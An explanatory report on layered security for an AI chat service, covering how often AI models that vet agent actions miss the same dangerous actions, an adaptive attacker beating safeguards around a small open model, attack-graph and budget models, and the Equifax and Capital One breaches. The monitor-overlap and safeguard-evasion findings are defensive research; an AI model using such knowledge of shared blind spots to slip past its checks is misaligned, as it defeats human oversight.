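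Suppose the chat service has a database sensor that catches every attack visible in the database, which is half of all attacks. A second database sensor would add nothing, however good it is. A crude sensor on web requests might catch 40% of the attacks that the database sensor can't see, and none of the others. By itself it would detect only 20% of attacks, but it would raise the total from 50% to 70%. In the WordPress test, some sensors each detected only half of the attacks, but a pair that detected different halves would have caught them all.

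Two exploits show that such a blind spot can exist, but not how common blind spots are. The simulated traffic also made some sensors look better than they would be in use. One web-request sensor scored 0.98 on simulated WordPress traffic but 0.84 on real traffic from a university department's server, which hosted many applications. The operating-system sensors had some of the best scores but could still produce tens of thousands of false alarms per dataset.

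### Rules and models that check an agent's actions

An AI agent can delete a database with one command, so some companies check each action before it runs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether such checks fail independently, using 1,119 written examples of actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The others were general-purpose AI models that judged whether to block each action, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Opus and Sonnet.

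The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5%, and Sonnet missed 17%. The table compares how many dangerous actions both checks in a pair missed with how many we would expect both to miss if they failed independently.

| Pair of checks | Predicted joint misses, out of 560 | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and Haiku | 8 | 9 |
| Rules and Opus | 8 | 7 |
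| Rules and Sonnet | 13 | 10 |
| Haiku and Opus | 6 | 29 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10 | 43 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10 | 49 |

The rules and Opus together missed 1.3% of the dangerous actions, compared with a predicted 1.4%. Haiku and Opus together missed 5.2%, compared with a predicted 1.1%. About half of the actions that got past one of these two models also got past the other. The pairs of models have dependence factors between 4 and 5, well above the factor of 2 in the earlier table of breaches.

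Yang also converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers, of the same average strength, that would produce it. On a stricter count, which treats sending an action to a human reviewer as a miss, any two models are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four are equivalent to about 1.65. The rules combined with one model are equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

Using models from different companies helped little. When Yang added a DeepSeek model, it overlapped with the OpenAI and Anthropic models about as much as the Anthropic models did with each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a different task. Nine models classified about 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes.

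The models' misses overlap partly because some dangerous actions are hard for any model to recognise. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses to this shared difficulty, depending on how it is measured, and could not establish the cause of the rest.

A check's own miss rate poorly predicted how much it added to other checks. On the stricter count, adding the rules to a group of three models caught about 21 more dangerous actions on average, while adding the fourth model caught five or six more. Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' misses by a fifth. The pack added nothing to any group of three models, because each group already caught everything the pack newly caught.

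A weak check adds little, even if it uses a different method. A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions, and adding it to a group of three models caught only about two more. The main rules were also weak outside the areas they covered. They missed 53% of a collection of actions involving cloud credentials, software deployment and similar matters, compared with about 6% of each of the other two collections. A layer that misses 53% lets through about half of whatever its partner misses, even if the two are fully independent.

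Yang does not claim that the rules and the models are independent, and the planned statistical tests for independence failed. Seven joint misses are compatible with a true joint-miss rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%. The result was less favourable on another team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases. On that collection, the pairs of rules and models were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

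The individual miss rates also differed between model versions. The version of Sonnet in the table missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while an older version missed 21 in a repeat of the test. But the difference between the two kinds of pair appeared with both versions, so a company that updates its models has some reason to expect their misses to keep overlapping.

### Attackers who adapt

Nobody in Yang's test was trying to get past the checks. The joint miss rate of 1.3% applies to a fixed set of actions, and an attacker who finds one of the seven that pass both checks can use it every time. The spammers in the drive-by test were real criminals, but they sent everyone the same attacks without adapting them to the products under test.

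*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around a small open-weight model against an adaptive attacker, a program that searched for ways past whichever defence it faced. It measured how often the attacker got the model to answer harmful requests. With no safeguard, 74% of attempts succeeded. Five safeguards left this rate almost unchanged, a sixth reduced it to 65%, and the seventh, a separate model trained to recognise harmful text, reduced it to 3%.

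Multiplying the attacker's success rates against the six weaker safeguards would predict that 14% of attempts get past all of them. That is a bad prediction because some attempts fail when the model itself doesn't comply, and the multiplication counts those failures six times. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead allowed for measured overlap by counting the requests for which the attacker had beaten each of the six separately, which predicted 47%. Even this was too low, as 57% of attempts succeeded when the attacker faced all six at once. The six layers together were only slightly better than the best of them alone.

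All seven layers together, including the strong safeguard, let through 2% of attempts. The strong safeguard alone let through 3%, which is too close to tell apart. A second kind of attack got past the strong safeguard 19% of the time. The seven layers also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, while the model with no safeguards refused 8%.

The main target was Vicuna-7B, a weakly safety-trained model from 2023, so the percentages don't apply to current commercial services. On a more strongly trained model, the six weaker safeguards together again let through more attacks than their separate results predicted. A company can avoid relying on such predictions by testing all its layers together against an attacker who can adapt to them.

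### Detection and prevention

The product and sensor tests measured whether a control would have raised an alarm, not whether it would have stopped the attack. In Yang's study, GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. If those count as caught, it missed 1.4% of the actions and was the most accurate of the four models. If nobody is there to review them, its miss rate rises to 9.8%, which is ordinary among the four.

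Preventive controls are also harder to test. Boggs and colleagues ran all 19 web sensors on recordings, and they note that a fixed recording cannot test a defence that intervenes. An attack may stop or change course when it meets a barrier, so researchers have to repeat it with the barrier in place. These experiments therefore do not measure how strongly failures of two preventive controls are correlated, such as those of a restricted database account and a virtual machine around the tool runner.

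If preventive controls rarely fail, testing whether they fail independently may be impractical. Suppose two barriers each fail once in 10,000 attempts. If they are independent, both will fail together about once in 100 million attempts, so checking would take hundreds of millions of varied attacks. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when software failures must be extremely rare, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to take it for granted. For controls that rarely fail, engineers have to look directly for shared parts, such as one administrator account that can switch off both barriers.

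## When does guarding more entry routes beat adding layers?

Guarding another route is usually better than adding a layer when that route is much easier than the others, because attackers can choose their route. Another layer is better once the routes are about equally hard, especially if it sits where several of them meet. Several models support both conclusions, but they all depend on a map of the routes, and a company's map is rarely complete.

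### Depth and width on a map

Drawing an attack graph, a map of an attacker's possible steps, is one way to look for parts that several defences share. Mell, Shook and Harang (2016), in *Measuring and Improving the Effectiveness of Defense-in-Depth Postures*, argue that measuring depth by the number of steps on the shortest route overstates the protection. They assume that an attacker who can exploit a flaw on one machine can exploit it on any other machine within reach. They therefore give each kind of flaw a colour and count each colour only once per route, so three servers in a row with the same unpatched flaw count as one obstacle.

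They define two measures:

- Depth is the fewest colours on any route from the attacker to the target.
- Width is the smallest number of colours whose removal would cut every route.

In these terms, a good defence is deep and narrow. Each layer should also be as strong as possible, but Mell and colleagues leave strength out of the calculation because it is difficult to assign accurately. Narrowness is compatible with defence in breadth, which takes less work in a narrow system because a few fixes close every route.

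For example, the company running the chat service might know of three routes to the weights.

| Route | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Through the gateway | A gateway flaw (g) and an inference engine flaw (e) |
| 2. Through the model supplier | A malicious model file that the company accepts (m) and the same engine flaw (e) |
| 3. Through the control plane | A stolen deployment credential (c) |

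The depth is 1, because the stolen credential is enough by itself. The width is 2, because no single fix closes all three routes. Fixing the engine flaw closes the first two, and dealing with the credential closes the third.

Another layer on the gateway route changes neither figure. A second check on the deployment credential, such as approval by a colleague, raises the depth to 2, because every route then has at least two different obstacles. The second check has to be of a different colour from the first. If it is a code sent to the laptop that holds the credential, anyone who steals the laptop gets both, and the depth is still 1.

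To raise the depth from 2 to 3, the company needs to add another obstacle to every route. It could do this with three separate controls, or with two if one sits behind the engine, where the first two routes have joined. A single control in front of the weights would be enough if all three routes had to pass through it.

The colours are cruder than the measurements of real layers because they allow only two cases. A second flaw is no obstacle if it has the same colour as the first, and a separate challenge if it has a different colour. The AI models that checked an agent's actions fell in between, since about half of what got past one also got past another.

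Both measures are also NP-hard to compute, and no known exact method is quick on every large graph, so Mell and colleagues approximate them. On random networks with ten tiers of 100 nodes and 300 kinds of flaw, their fastest colour-aware method for depth took 0.3 seconds on a laptop. The company can work out three routes by hand, but a large backend would need such a method, which also lists the flaws most worth fixing.

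### Flaws that nobody has found yet

A graph of known flaws shows no way into a fully patched network. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) counts how many different unknown flaws, or zero-days, an attacker would need to reach a target. It doesn't estimate how likely each flaw is, and assumes only that an attacker is less likely to have several usable zero-days at once than to have one.

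The example network has a firewall and two machines. The first machine runs a web server and SSH, a remote login program. The second runs only SSH, and the firewall blocks outside connections to it. None of this software has a known flaw, so a vulnerability scanner would report the network as secure. But a single zero-day in SSH would let an attacker take over the first machine and then use the same flaw on the second. If the administrator allows only certain addresses to reach SSH on the first machine, every route to the second machine requires at least two different zero-days.

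With that rule in place, replacing SSH with a different program on one of the machines would not raise the count, because the attacker's shortest routes use an SSH flaw only once. Restricting what SSH can do on the second machine would raise it to three, because every route ends there. Wang and colleagues note that diversity, isolation, firewalls and other ways of hardening a network don't always raise the count.

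The method covers unknown flaws in known machines. It includes connections that a firewall currently blocks, since the firewall may itself have a flaw. But somebody has to list the machines, services and connections before using it. The count also gives a zero-day in a mature program such as SSH the same weight as one in an inference engine that changes every few weeks, although the one in the inference engine is probably easier to find.

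### From counts to probabilities

Once every route has two obstacles, depth and width can't show which is easiest, so the company needs at least rough probabilities. If three routes succeed independently with probabilities r₁, r₂ and r₃, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)

Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time through the gateway, 1% through a supplier and 10% through stolen credentials. The table compares an attacker who tries all three routes with one who tries only the easiest.

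| Change | Attacker tries every route | Attacker tries the easiest route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 10% |
| Gateway route ten times harder | 11.0% | 10% |
| Credential route twice as hard | 6.9% | 5% |
| Credential route ten times harder | 3.0% | 1% |

Making the gateway route ten times harder helps less than making the credential route twice as hard. Even closing the gateway route would only lower the total to 10.9%, and cutting the credential route's chance from 10% to 9.1% would do the same. Work on the gateway doesn't help against an attacker who tries only the easiest route.

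The first two routes aren't independent, since both need the engine flaw, but this makes little difference here. If each of the three flaws on those routes has a 10% chance of being usable, the chance that at least one route works is 11.7% instead of 11.8%.

The choice changes once the credential route is down to 1% like the others. Suppose the company can now afford one more control that stops nine attempts in ten. Putting it on the credential route would lower the total from 3.0% to 2.1%. Putting it behind the inference engine, where it covers both of the other routes, would lower the total to 1.2%. This favours another layer, although an attacker who needs only one good route would still have the credential route at 1%. The company needs both controls to bring every route down to 0.1%.

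Adding a control can also weaken an existing one. In *Defining a Model for Defense-In-Depth*, Sullivan and Locasto ran two antivirus products together on standard test files, and the pairing made a product's protection fail in about a quarter of the tests. This was a small experiment with one kind of product. The paper distinguishes coverage (everything that at least one control examines) from redundancy (how much the controls' coverage overlaps). Interference is much less likely when a new control extends coverage to a route that had no control before.

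### Dividing a budget

*Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004) shows how to divide a defence budget when an attacker needs to defeat only one component. The most attractive component to attack is the one with the lowest ratio of attack cost to chance of success. The defender should spend only on that component until it is no more attractive than the next, then spend on both, keeping them equally attractive, until they match the third, and so on.

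Suppose each attempt on any of the three routes costs the attacker £1,000. The credential route then costs £10,000 per expected success, and each of the others costs £100,000. The company should spend its whole budget on the credential route until an attempt there costs £10,000, which makes the cost per expected success equal across all three routes. To keep those costs equal, it should split any further money in proportion to the routes' chances of success. The credential route still gets £10 of every £12 because an attempt on it is ten times as likely to succeed as an attempt on either of the others.

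This rule assumes that attackers know the defences, that spending on defence makes an attempt more expensive without changing its chance of success, and that each pound spent has the same effect on every component. If a less attractive component is much cheaper to protect, it may make sense to protect it first. Azaiez and Bier also acknowledge that some computer attacks cost the attacker almost nothing. For those attacks, it makes more sense to assume that defences lower the chance of success. AISI's search of a cloud platform, which cost less than £150, suggests that such cheap attacks may be becoming the norm.

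*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* allows for routes that branch and join. Each step in its attack graph has an attack surface, which measures how hard the step is to defend. The attacker's cost is the sum over the steps on the chosen route:

cost = (spending on step 1 ÷ its attack surface) + (spending on step 2 ÷ its attack surface) + …

The defender tries to minimise the attacker's return, which is the value of everything taken along the route divided by this cost. If only one thing is worth taking, the best defence is a perimeter. The defender finds the set of steps with the smallest total attack surface that separates the attacker from the target, and divides the whole budget among those steps in proportion to their attack surfaces.

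This perimeter can be inside the network rather than at its edge. Suppose the attack surfaces in the chat service are 4 for the gateway, 2 for accepting model files, 3 for the engine and 1 for the deployment credential. The company could guard the gateway, the model files and the credential, with a total surface of 7, or the engine and the credential, with a total of 4. With a budget of 100, the first choice makes every route cost the attacker about 14. The second makes every route cost 25, with 75 spent on the engine, 25 on the credential and nothing on the gateway. For a defender who makes spot checks, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) similarly shows that the best strategy is to guard the smallest set of points between the entry and the target, and that the best point on any one path is the one nearest the target.

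Leaving the gateway undefended would be foolish in practice, because customers' credentials pass through it. When several points hold value, the best strategy in the budget model is to spread spending across layers, as in its data-centre example. Suppose the web server is worth 1 to an attacker and the database 9, their attack surfaces are 9 and 1, and the budget is 18. If the defender spends everything on the web server, an attacker who goes on to the database gets back five times the cost of the attack. If the defender spends everything on the database, the web server costs nothing to attack. An equal split is best, because the attacker then only breaks even on either target.

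In the model, a single line of defence is best for a single asset, partly because the model assumes that each extra pound spent on a step raises the attacker's cost by the same amount. The paper's justification is that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a roughly constant rate, so nobody ever finishes securing it. Lohn assumed instead that halving a layer's failure rate doubles its price. Each improvement to a control then costs more than the last, so a second layer becomes worthwhile much sooner, even with one asset to protect. The model's assumption fits general work such as looking for flaws better than it fits a single patch or permission, which either closes a route or doesn't.

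### Waiting to see what attackers do

When British banks began to require a PIN for card payments in shops, fraud there fell, but criminals copied British cards and used them at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud in online and telephone purchases also rose much more than the banks had forecast. Böhme and Moore (2010) use this history to illustrate their "iterated weakest link" model. In each round, the defender chooses which threats to guard against, and the attacker then uses the cheapest remaining attack if it is profitable. The defender knows what each defence costs but is unsure what each attack costs the attacker.

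In the example, an asset worth $1 million faces 25 possible threats, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The table compares a defender who can invest only once with one who can add defences after seeing attacks.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences if investing once | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences if able to add more | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
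| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender who can invest only once buys an extra defence when slightly unsure, but gives up when very unsure because any one defence is likely to be in the wrong place. A defender who can invest again later starts with fewer defences and lets the attacker reveal the weak ones. At an uncertainty of 1, this leads to more attacks but raises the return on security spending from 31% to 53%. Large upfront costs make waiting less attractive, and at moderate uncertainty they make it worthwhile to buy more protection in advance.

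The model includes only the defender's own losses. Böhme and Moore note that insecurity also harms the public, so a policy that suits the company may not suit everyone else. If the chat service waits for a breach to find out that its customer database is weak, its customers suffer much of the harm.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* gives a more exact method for learning from attacks. At first, the defender has no map and spends nothing. After each attack, the defender moves part of the budget towards the steps that the attacker used, favouring those that are easier to defend. Over many attacks, the attacker's average profit approaches what it would have been against the best fixed defence designed with full knowledge of the map. The gap is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attacks, so reducing it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many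 attacks.

The method can even do better than planning when the planner doesn't know what attackers want. If ten accounts look the same but only one holds anything valuable, a planner who spreads the budget evenly gives that account a tenth of it. The attacker's return is then ten times as high as against a defender who knew which account mattered. A defender who watches the attacks soon learns which one it is. The paper warns against overreacting to the latest attack and recommends considering all past attacks, with less weight on older ones.

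Learning in this way works only if the defender can observe attacks, survive them and move money freely. A company can usually survive stolen GPU time and fake accounts, because it can shut off access and limit further losses. It can't recover from theft of the weights in this way, because it can't take back a copy. It might therefore wait and see with GPU theft and fake accounts, but guard every known route to the weights in advance. Attacks are also hard to observe, given that outsiders were the first to detect nearly half of the intrusions in Mandiant's cases.

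A company can also spend money to reduce its uncertainty before an attack. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model by treating security work during software development as a way to learn about vulnerabilities and make attacks more expensive. The same money therefore improves the software and helps the company choose later defences.

### Uncertain numbers and missing routes

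The probabilities on attack graphs often have little evidence behind them. In an illustrative example, *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) gives a Windows flaw a success probability of 0.88 because its severity score is 8.8 out of 10. But a severity score doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed. Treating it as a probability implies that an attack through two such flaws would succeed 77% of the time, regardless of who was defending the system.

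A better source is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses data to estimate the probability that somebody somewhere will exploit a given flaw. *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs with a Case Study* (2026) describes recent work that combines these estimates into probabilities for whole paths. But they don't measure the chance that an attempt against one company succeeds. EPSS also covers only catalogued software flaws, so it has no figure for a stolen deployment credential. For steps other than exploits, *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) uses relevance scores derived with a language model. The benefit of a defence is no easier to establish. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) says the effectiveness of the controls in its model is "not empirically observed".

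Rough numbers can be enough to choose between two options. In the three-route example, making the credential route twice as hard is better than making the gateway route ten times harder if the credential route succeeds more than about 1.8% of the time. The company's estimate was 10%, so it could be more than five times too high without changing the decision. The total of 11.8% is much less reliable than this ranking. If two options have similar results, the company should probably choose on cost and convenience instead.

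Finding the best combination of many controls is harder than comparing two. *Structured but Fragile* gives an example with a four-node network and a budget for two controls, where it is easy to try every combination, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 controls from 100. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes such budget problems as often intractable. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) simplifies its graph because a single program can have dozens or hundreds of vulnerabilities, and argues that this is good enough for deciding broadly where to concentrate.

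Attackers can change routes during an attack as well as between attacks. In Azaiez and Bier's model, an attacker who gives up on one component can't return to it after trying another. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) drops this restriction and lets the attacker choose the next control based on how often attacks on each have already failed. It finds that assuming attackers follow a simple rule of thumb can leave the defender much worse off. The defender in this model must also limit how much the controls slow attackers down, because extreme settings penalise legitimate users. For example, a long lock-out on the gateway would annoy customers while an attacker moved on to the supplier.

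Missing routes are a bigger problem than wrong probabilities, because a route that isn't on the map can't be included in the budget calculation. Drawing the map from reports of past attacks helps only partly. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a graph built from documented attacks reflects the biases of the people who reported them, so it is likely to omit routes that victims rarely notice or disclose.

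Suppose the company has made the credential route twice as hard, so the total chance of a theft appears to be 6.9%. If a forgotten storage account also holds a copy of the weights, and attempts to steal it succeed 10% of the time, the real figure is 16.2%. Even if the chance that such a copy existed were only one in ten, an audit sure to find and remove it would lower the expected risk by about 0.9 percentage points, about as much as making the gateway route ten times harder.

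## How do compartments limit the damage of a web backend breach?

Compartments remove connections and permissions that a component doesn't need. This makes an intruder's next move harder however the intruder got in, so compartments can limit a breach even when it comes through a route the company hadn't mapped. An intruder who takes over a component can still use the connections and permissions it does need. In the breaches of the credit bureau Equifax and the bank Capital One, intruders reached millions of people's records through access that the compromised servers had no evident need for.

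### A break-in on a flat network

Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in the chat service's application server and can run commands there. In a flat version of the service, every machine accepts connections from every other, and the administrators use one password for all of them. The application server logs in to the customer database with administrator rights, and any machine can send data anywhere on the internet. This set-up is convenient because nothing fails for lack of permission. But if the intruder finds the shared password in a deployment script, they can get into all seven components within minutes.

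### Six boundaries

The company can start by restricting network connections between components. The seven components could open 42 connections among themselves, counting each direction separately, but the service needs only 11. The gateway calls the application server, which calls the database, the tool runner and the inference engine. The engine calls the weights store when it starts, and the control plane calls the other six components. A default-deny rule blocks every other connection. The intruder in the application server can then no longer connect to the gateway, the weights store or the control plane. They can still connect to the inference engine, though, and a flaw in it could get them onto a GPU host, which is allowed to call the weights store.

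Network rules usually go by a machine's address, which reveals little about the program making the call. The company can also give each service its own identity, typically a cryptographic key with a certificate, and have the receiving service check which service is calling and what it is allowed to do. The weights store would then reject the application server's requests even if somebody opened the network between them by mistake. But an intruder who controls the application server can use its identity and will pass every check the server would pass.

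A password in a settings file works until somebody changes it, which may be years later. A short-lived credential might expire after an hour, and the service automatically gets a new one, so a copy found later in a log or backup is useless. This does little against an intruder who is still on the machine and can take each new credential. An hour is also longer than the 29 minutes that the criminal intruders in CrowdStrike's data took on average to begin lateral movement. AI services have also introduced new long-lived credentials. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), a study by a company that sells cloud monitoring, gives the API keys for Amazon Bedrock and Google's Gemini as examples.

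The database can limit what the application server reads. When a customer logs in, the gateway issues a token, a signed statement of who the customer is. The application server sends the token with each query, and the database checks the signature and returns only that customer's records. Without the signature check, an intruder who controlled the application server could get any customer's records.

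Signed tokens provide a different protection from parameterised queries, which Antunes and Vieira, in *Defending against Web Application Vulnerabilities*, call the most effective way to avoid injection attacks. A parameterised query fixes the structure of the command in advance, so text that a customer types can't change it. It doesn't help once an intruder controls the application server and can write new queries. Signed tokens still limit which records the intruder can get, although the intruder can collect tokens as they arrive. If the service has 100,000 customers and 2,000 use it each day, the intruder gets at most 2,000 customers' records on the first day and 28,000 after two weeks, instead of all 100,000 at once.

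Egress filtering limits where a component may send data. The application server in the example doesn't need to open connections to the internet, so the company can block them all. The intruder then can't download attack tools directly or upload the database to a server of their own. Data can still leave in replies to the intruder's own chat requests, or through the tool runner, which has to fetch web pages. If the company allows connections to its cloud provider's storage service for backups, the intruder may also be able to open an account with the same provider and upload the data there.

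Finally, the company can split its customers into cells, each with its own application server, database and credentials. With ten equal cells, an intruder in one application server would collect at most 2,800 customers' records in two weeks instead of 28,000. But all the cells run the same software, so the flaw that let an intruder into one will probably let them into the rest. Cells help most if somebody notices the repeated attacks. If the company has a 20% chance of noticing each break-in, an intruder has about an 11% chance of getting into all ten cells unnoticed. The company also has to update and back up ten databases, with some spare capacity in each.

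The table shows what the intruder in the application server can reach on the flat network and with all six boundaries in place.

| Component | Flat network | Compartmented |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Customers' credentials and the encryption keys | No connection; only the tokens it passes on |
| Customer database | Every table, with the right to change or delete it | Records of customers in one cell who use the service during the break-in |
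| Tool runner | Full control | Can submit programs and web requests, as the application server normally does |
| Inference engine and GPU hosts | Full control, including a copy of the weights | Can submit prompts; needs another flaw to go further |
| Weights store | The master copy | No connection and no permission |
| Control plane | Full control of every component | No connection and no permission |
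| Internet | Any destination | Only through gateway replies and the tool runner |

Even in the compartmented version, the intruder can read the conversations that pass through the application server and change the answers. The server needs this access to handle conversations, so no boundary around it can prevent this.

### Equifax, 2017

Equifax ran an online portal where people could dispute errors in their credit reports. The portal used Apache Struts, a common set of tools for building web applications. In March 2017 a US government team publicised a flaw in Struts, and two days later unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems and found it there. Equifax sent the warning to its administrators, but the mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for the portal never got it. Equifax scanned its own systems a week later but missed the flaw.

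GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes what happened next, mostly from Equifax's own account. From 13 May, attackers used the portal to search for sensitive data. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them go beyond the portal's three databases and into 48 unrelated ones. They took personal information on at least 145.5 million people.

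The attackers could get from the portal to those 48 databases because Equifax had not segmented the databases from one another and had left working passwords where an intruder could read them. A default-deny rule would have made the passwords useless from the portal. If Equifax had not left the passwords readable, the attackers would have needed another way to log in. Neither measure would have protected the portal's own three databases.

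The attackers stayed for about 76 days. Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack, but a digital certificate it needed had expired about ten months before the breach, so the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected. The attackers sent the data out in small amounts over ordinary encrypted web connections. When an administrator replaced the certificate on 29 July, signs of the intrusion appeared, and Equifax took the portal offline the next day.

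Equifax officials also blamed the lack of any limit on how often a user could query the databases. The attackers ran about 9,000 queries, which GAO calls many more than normal operations would need. But spread evenly over 76 days, that is one query every 12 minutes. A limit on queries per minute might never have triggered, whereas a single query from the portal to an unrelated database would have been suspicious. Segmentation can therefore help with detection by defining which connections are abnormal.

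Afterwards, Equifax told GAO that it had restricted traffic between internal servers and tightened access to particular systems. GAO did not check these measures itself.

### Capital One, 2019

Capital One rented servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and ran a web application firewall, a server meant to filter out malicious web requests. According to Krebs on Security (2019), an intruder got in through the firewall using server-side request forgery (SSRF), tricking a server into sending requests to internal addresses that the attacker cannot reach directly.

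The internal address in this case was the metadata service. AWS attaches to a rented machine a role, an identity with a set of permissions. Software on the machine gets temporary credentials for that role from the metadata service. Only software on the machine can reach the service directly, but a misconfigured firewall can forward an outsider's request to it.

FBI agent Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, describes three commands in a file that the intruder left online. The first obtained the credentials of the firewall's role. The second used them to list more than 700 of the bank's AWS storage folders, called buckets. The third copied data from the buckets that the role had permission to read. The intruder, a former Amazon engineer named Paige Thompson, took personal information on 98 million Americans.

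The firewall had a separate identity, but this boundary failed because the firewall's role could list and read the bank's stored files. Krebs on Security calls these permissions excessive. A firewall that filters web requests has no obvious need to read credit card applications. Without that permission, the same request forgery would have produced credentials that couldn't open the files.

Credential expiry would have done little here. AWS describes the metadata service's credentials as temporary and frequently rotated, but anyone who could still exploit the firewall could run the first command again and get new ones. Egress filtering on the bank's servers probably would not have stopped the copying either. The logs show copy commands coming from an address belonging to a commercial privacy service, so the intruder was using the stolen credentials from outside, directly against Amazon's storage.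 Restricting the role's credentials to the bank's own network would have been more useful.

Capital One limited the damage by encrypting some of the most sensitive details or replacing them with stand-in values (tokenisation). This is probably why the stolen data contained only about 120,000 readable Social Security numbers, or roughly one for every 800 people affected.

The bank also missed a clear warning. The firewall's role did not normally list buckets, but it did so several times on 22 March 2019, from addresses that Martini believed belonged to the anonymity network Tor. An alert on that command could have exposed the intrusion the same day. Instead, the bank learned of it from an outsider's email on 17 July.

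Thompson used the same method on many other AWS customers, which allows a rough comparison of how much permissions matter. According to *USA v. Thompson* (2025), a Ninth Circuit ruling on the sentence, Thompson got credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30. Thompson downloaded data "if the credentials permitted", so narrower permissions may have protected some of the others. The ruling doesn't give a number, and some may have had nothing that interested Thompson. Thompson also used some victims' credentials to create virtual servers and mine cryptocurrency at the victims' expense. An AI company whose service roles can start new machines risks losing GPU time in the same way.

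The US bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud (OCC, 2020). It also found that the bank's internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses in its cloud systems, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*.

### What the cloud providers changed

In November 2019 AWS introduced a second version of the metadata service. As AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains, software must start a session with a PUT request before it can ask for credentials. Misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on this type of web request. The service replies with a secret token, which the software must include in every later request. The service issues no token if the request has a header that proxies normally add to forwarded traffic.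 By default, the network discards the reply containing the token if it travels beyond the machine.

AWS says this protects against the vast majority of the request forgery flaws it analysed. It doesn't stop an intruder who can run commands on the machine, because the intruder can start a session just as the legitimate software does.

How much blame AWS deserved is disputed. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a statement from Senator Ron Wyden's office, two US senators argued that Amazon's competitors had dealt with request forgery years earlier and that Amazon shared responsibility for the theft. An Amazon spokesperson replied, in The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*, that the forgery was one of many steps and that the intruder could have used other methods. If the intruder could run arbitrary commands on the firewall, Amazon was right, and the new version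 would not have helped. If the intruder could only make the firewall forward requests, the new version probably would have helped. Narrower permissions would have limited the theft in either case. AWS also promised to help customers narrow permissions, and its security chief said the company would "redouble" its efforts, according to Banking Dive.

The protection spread slowly because AWS left the old version switched on by default. Four years after introducing the new version, AWS (2023) made it the only option for machines started through its console's quick-start menu. AWS (2024) then let customers make it the default for all new machines in an account. Customers can now also block any new machine that would use the old version, but AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* notes that machines already using the old version are unaffected.

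Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* for 2024 found that organisations required the new version on an average of 47% of their AWS machines, up from 25% a year earlier. Across all machines the figure was 32%, so organisations with many machines must tend to protect a smaller share of them. Azure and Google Cloud enforced similar protections by default. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) put the share of AWS machines at one in two, with a lower share among older machines. These figures measure how common the protection is and don't show how many thefts it has prevented.

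Excessive permissions are still common. Datadog reported in 2024 that more than 18% of AWS machines and 33% of Google Cloud machines had sensitive permissions that an intruder on the machine could gain.

### Firewalls in the field

Default-deny rules protect a network only if the real firewall matches the design. *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs* (Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues, 2005) describes NetSPA, a tool built at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to check this. NetSPA reads the firewalls' rules and the results of a vulnerability scan, works out which machines can connect to which, and draws an attack graph from an intruder's starting point. It assumes the worst case, that an intruder will exploit any flaw they can reach, and then tests which fixes would protect the most.

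Researchers tried NetSPA on three working networks, one at a military site and two at a laboratory, each with between 200 and 3,400 computers. Vulnerability scans typically found flaws on hundreds of machines. NetSPA usually narrowed these to fewer than ten "stepping-stone" machines through which an outsider could get into the rest of the network. When analysts checked those machines by hand, they found incorrect firewall rules, servers that needed patches, and some false alarms from the scanner.

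*Validating and Restoring Defense in Depth Using Attack Graphs*, a 2006 paper on the same tool, describes field trials on networks of up to 3,400 hosts. According to the summary published by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the trials showed that firewalls often fail to provide defence in depth because of misconfiguration and critical unpatched flaws, and that a short list of fixes could restore it in every case.

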